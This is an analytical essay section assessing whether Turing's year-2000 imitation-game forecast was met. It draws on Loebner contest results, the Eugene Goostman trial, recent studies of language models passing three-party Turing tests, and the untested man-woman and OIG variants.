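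The remark doesn't contradict the 1950 forecast, because a machine could fool an average interrogator three times in ten after five minutes and still have no real chance against Newman with unlimited time. The remark is harder to reconcile with the 1951 talk. In that talk Turing also left out the five minutes and the 30 per cent, and apparently had one witness in mind, yet he still thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely difficult to tell the machine's answers from a man's. He may have become more cautious in the eight months between the broadcasts, or he may have been agreeing with a colleague on air without thinking much about the dates he had given earlier.

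## Did the forecast come true on each reading?

Turing set his forecast for about 2000, and a contest held that year showed fairly clearly that it had not yet come true for the standard game. Later results show how late it came true, but nearly all of them also come from the standard game.

### The contest in 2000

In early 2000 Dartmouth College hosted a conference on the future of the Turing test, along with that year's Loebner contest, in which six programs and four people took part. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), judges were 91 per cent accurate after five minutes and 93 per cent after 15. Turing had expected no more than 70 per cent after five minutes, so the programs fell short of his forecast by 21 percentage points. One question that helped judges identify the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down.

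The contest differed from Turing's game in that judges spoke to the ten contestants separately and ranked them from most to least human, so they could misjudge a person without misjudging a machine. Three of the four people each struck at least one judge as a computer. If the 91 per cent covers all ten contestants equally, and every error was about a program, the programs passed for human in at most 15 per cent of their conversations, half of what the forecast required.

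Moor, who coordinated the contest, concluded in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* that it had disconfirmed the forecast. He also cited the absence of any serious competitor from AI research, a reason he needed because six weak entries can't show that nobody could have written a better program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that entrants were widely thought to be after the minor prize for the year's best program. Moor's conclusion gains support from the encyclopedia's report that major figures in the field found the contest embarrassing because a program that could converse decently for five minutes was still so far off.

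Hauser (2001), in *Look who's moving the goal posts now*, called the result an "abject failure" of the prediction and took it as evidence that the test is not too easy. He thought Turing's other forecast, about how people would speak of machines thinking, had come true.

All these verdicts concern telling machines from humans. There seems to be no record of anyone running the man-woman game with a machine in 2000. A program that couldn't pass for a person would probably have done badly at imitating a woman too, although an interrogator who didn't suspect a machine might have overlooked more of its mistakes.

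### Eugene Goostman's 33 per cent

Moor told the student newspaper that it would be "a long, long time" before a program fooled anyone after five minutes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that the best program at the 2008 Loebner contest fooled three of 12 judges. One more judge would have taken it past 30 per cent. With so few judges, the result is compatible with a true fooling rate anywhere between about 9 and 53 per cent.

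In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a program that played a 13-year-old boy, fooled 33 per cent of its judges, and the University of Reading announced a milestone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was very small and gave no strong grounds for thinking that an average interrogator would do as badly as those judges. In one-off competitions, PC Therapist had already fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot had done better still in 2011. Anyone who counts Goostman's score as fulfilling Turing's forecast for 2000 would have to say that PC Therapist fulfilled it nine years early.

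Karl MacDorman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, made a different objection in Popular Science's *Lie Like A Lady*. He said that Turing never proposed a test in which a computer pretends to be human, and that Goostman had played a boy instead of a woman and had not competed against a man. The first claim is hard to reconcile with page 442 of Turing's paper or with the 1952 broadcast. The complaint that Goostman did not compete against a man is sounder as a point about the OIG Test, which needs a human baseline.

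### Five minutes with a language model

Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, preprint 2025) provided much better evidence. They analysed 1,023 games between 284 participants, some of them undergraduates in San Diego and the rest recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators knew that one of the two was an AI, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

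Three of the programs were large language models, which learn to produce text from the statistics of a very large body of writing. The fourth was a version of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Two of the language models played some games with only background information and a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In other games they also had the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

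| Program | Interrogators right, all games | Students | Prolific | At or below 70% overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | 31% | 24% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 44% | 55% | 35% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 62% | 74% | 53% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | 72% | 58% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 77% | 82% | 73% | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 79% | 83% | 75% | No |

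Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73 per cent of games, far above the 30 per cent needed to meet Turing's forecast. Without the persona, it still met the forecast overall, but not among the students, who were right 72 per cent of the time, above the forecast's limit of 70. The overall result without the persona is uncertain, because with 141 games the true fooling rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 44 per cent.

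ELIZA's score shows how low Turing's threshold is. This 1960s program missed it by about seven percentage points overall, and by less than three on Prolific. With 133 games, its true fooling rate could be as high as 31 per cent, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that ELIZA falls short. Many interrogators judged it to be the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote that an AI would not be so rude. That reasoning depends on experience with polite chatbots, which few people had in 2000, so ELIZA might well have scored lower then.

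Jones and Bergen require a fooling rate of at least 50 per cent for a pass, a stricter standard than the forecast. They argue that the persona does not invalidate the result, because every AI system needs some programming or instruction. This seems right for the forecast, since Turing wrote about what programmers could make computers do. They also suggest that the human players might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but the standard game can't settle whether they would have.

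The models' success did not depend on the five-minute limit. Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games on Prolific in which every conversation lasted 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59.3 per cent of its games and LLaMa in 55.6 per cent. The extra time did seem to help them against ELIZA, which fooled them in only 16.8 per cent.

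The largest experiment used a format that was easier for the machine. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study by Jannai and colleagues in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with one hidden partner, either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players were right 60 per cent of the time. This is also below Turing's 70 per cent, but the players had less than half of his five minutes and no human to compare the model with.

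In a newer study from Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish speakers to catch a model more easily than Americans had, because models train on much less Finnish than English. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Even if all three undecided judges had guessed correctly, only 56 per cent of the verdicts would have been right.

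The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own persona instructions. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that required. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out, although the researchers also had it match the length of the human's answers. Judges often relied on slang and colloquial grammar to find the human, and when they did, they were wrong more often than right.

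### A men's score to compare with

Temtsin and colleagues obtained a very different result, in a study whose latest version dates from August 2026. They ran 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from 2023, tried to pass for human, and another 37 in which a man tried to pass for a woman. Neither had a time limit. Interrogators were right in 36 of the games with the model and in 16 of the games with the men. (One sentence in their paper attaches these results to the wrong games, but its tables have them the right way round.)

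GPT-4-Turbo's fooling rate was therefore about 3 per cent, and the men's was about 57 per cent. The model failed by a wide margin under Copeland's scoring rule, which compares a machine posing as a human with men posing as women. It would also have missed the forecast's 30 per cent, though the forecast allowed only five minutes of questioning.

This contradicts the newer results less than it seems to. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators also correctly identified GPT-4o, which had no persona, as the machine nearly four times in five. The lack of a time limit probably matters less, since GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 both did well in longer games. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent cannot be compared with the men's 57 to show that it passes on Copeland's rule, because the rule requires both figures to come from the same experiment, and these came from different interrogators under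 different conditions.

The men's score is perhaps the more surprising, because men consistently failed at this game in *Testing the Turing Test*. In Temtsin's experiment they won more often than they lost, but if the interrogators had guessed by coin toss, about half of all such experiments would have given a result at least as far from an even split. So the men may have played well, or the interrogators may have been unable to tell men from women by text. If the latter, the human baseline is little evidence of anyone's talent for impersonation.

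None of this was the OIG Test. The men did what Sterrett's test asks of them, but the machine did not play a woman.

### Has anyone run the OIG Test?

Shah and Warwick had a great deal of relevant data by 2016, from more than 400 five-minute tests with six machines and over 80 interrogators. They asked interrogators whether each hidden player was a machine or a human and, if human, whether male or female. One interrogator took a female cybernetics student for a man. Another classified Eugene Goostman, the supposed boy, as a woman. In Shah and Warwick, in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*|

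, a companion paper on a related experiment, interrogators assigned the wrong sex half the time to players they had identified as human.

Shah and Warwick did not compare a machine posing as a woman with a man posing as one. They oppose such a test because the result would depend on stereotypes about women, and they object that Sterrett gives no empirical evidence that her two tests yield different results. The second objection is fair but limited, because her claim that the results can differ follows from how each test is scored and needs no experiment. It is still an open question whether they differ for any particular machine.

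They also propose having interrogators classify each player as a machine, a man or a woman. This would be useful in an OIG Test, because it would show whether a machine lost by seeming male or by seeming not to be human.

The Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues is the test closest to the OIG Test. It replaces "a woman" with a named person, which Sterrett's argument allows. An interrogator who knows the target has ten minutes to tell the real person from an impersonator. Friends posing as one another fooled interrogators in 13 of 30 rounds, or 43 per cent. A system built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to ten years of one researcher's messages, posed as him and fooled his friends and colleagues in seven of 20 rounds, or 35 per cent.

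On those figures, the machine exceeds 30 per cent but falls short of the human baseline. That shortfall could easily be luck, and the two sets of rounds used different interrogators and targets, so the comparison does not control for the interrogators' skill. In another ten rounds, the system and a friend both posed as the researcher, and interrogators preferred the system in seven.

There seems to be no record of a full run of the OIG Test, in which a machine and men take turns playing the woman's rival. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) covers a similar subject, how people perceive gender performance by language models.

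A current model would probably reach 30 per cent in the man-woman game. Interrogators who are looking for a machine already fail to identify it, and they do little better than chance at telling men from women. Whether the model would match the men is harder to guess, because the men's scores have varied so much between experiments.

### The storage clause and the verdicts

Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits is the part of the forecast that recent successes do not meet. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times his figure. ELIZA would fit easily within 10⁹ bits, but it fell short of the 30 per cent. A language model much smaller than LLaMa might meet both figures, but none of these experiments tested one.

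The first three rows of the table give verdicts on the forecast, and the last two give verdicts based on a relative pass mark. The 2026 verdicts are only about the level of play, because a later result can't make the forecast's date correct.

| Reading | 2000 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game, fooling rate of at least 30% in five minutes | Missed: judges 91% right at the Loebner contest | Met: GPT-4.5 with a persona reached 73% |
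| The same, with storage of about 10⁹ bits | Missed | Not shown: ELIZA reached 23% |
| Man-woman game, fooling rate of at least 30% in five minutes | Untested, probably missed | Untested, probably met |
| OIG Test: machine fools interrogators as often as men do, both posing as women | Untested | Untested |
| Copeland's rule: machine posing as human does as well as men posing as women | No matched men's score | GPT-4-Turbo failed, 3% to 57%; newer models untested |
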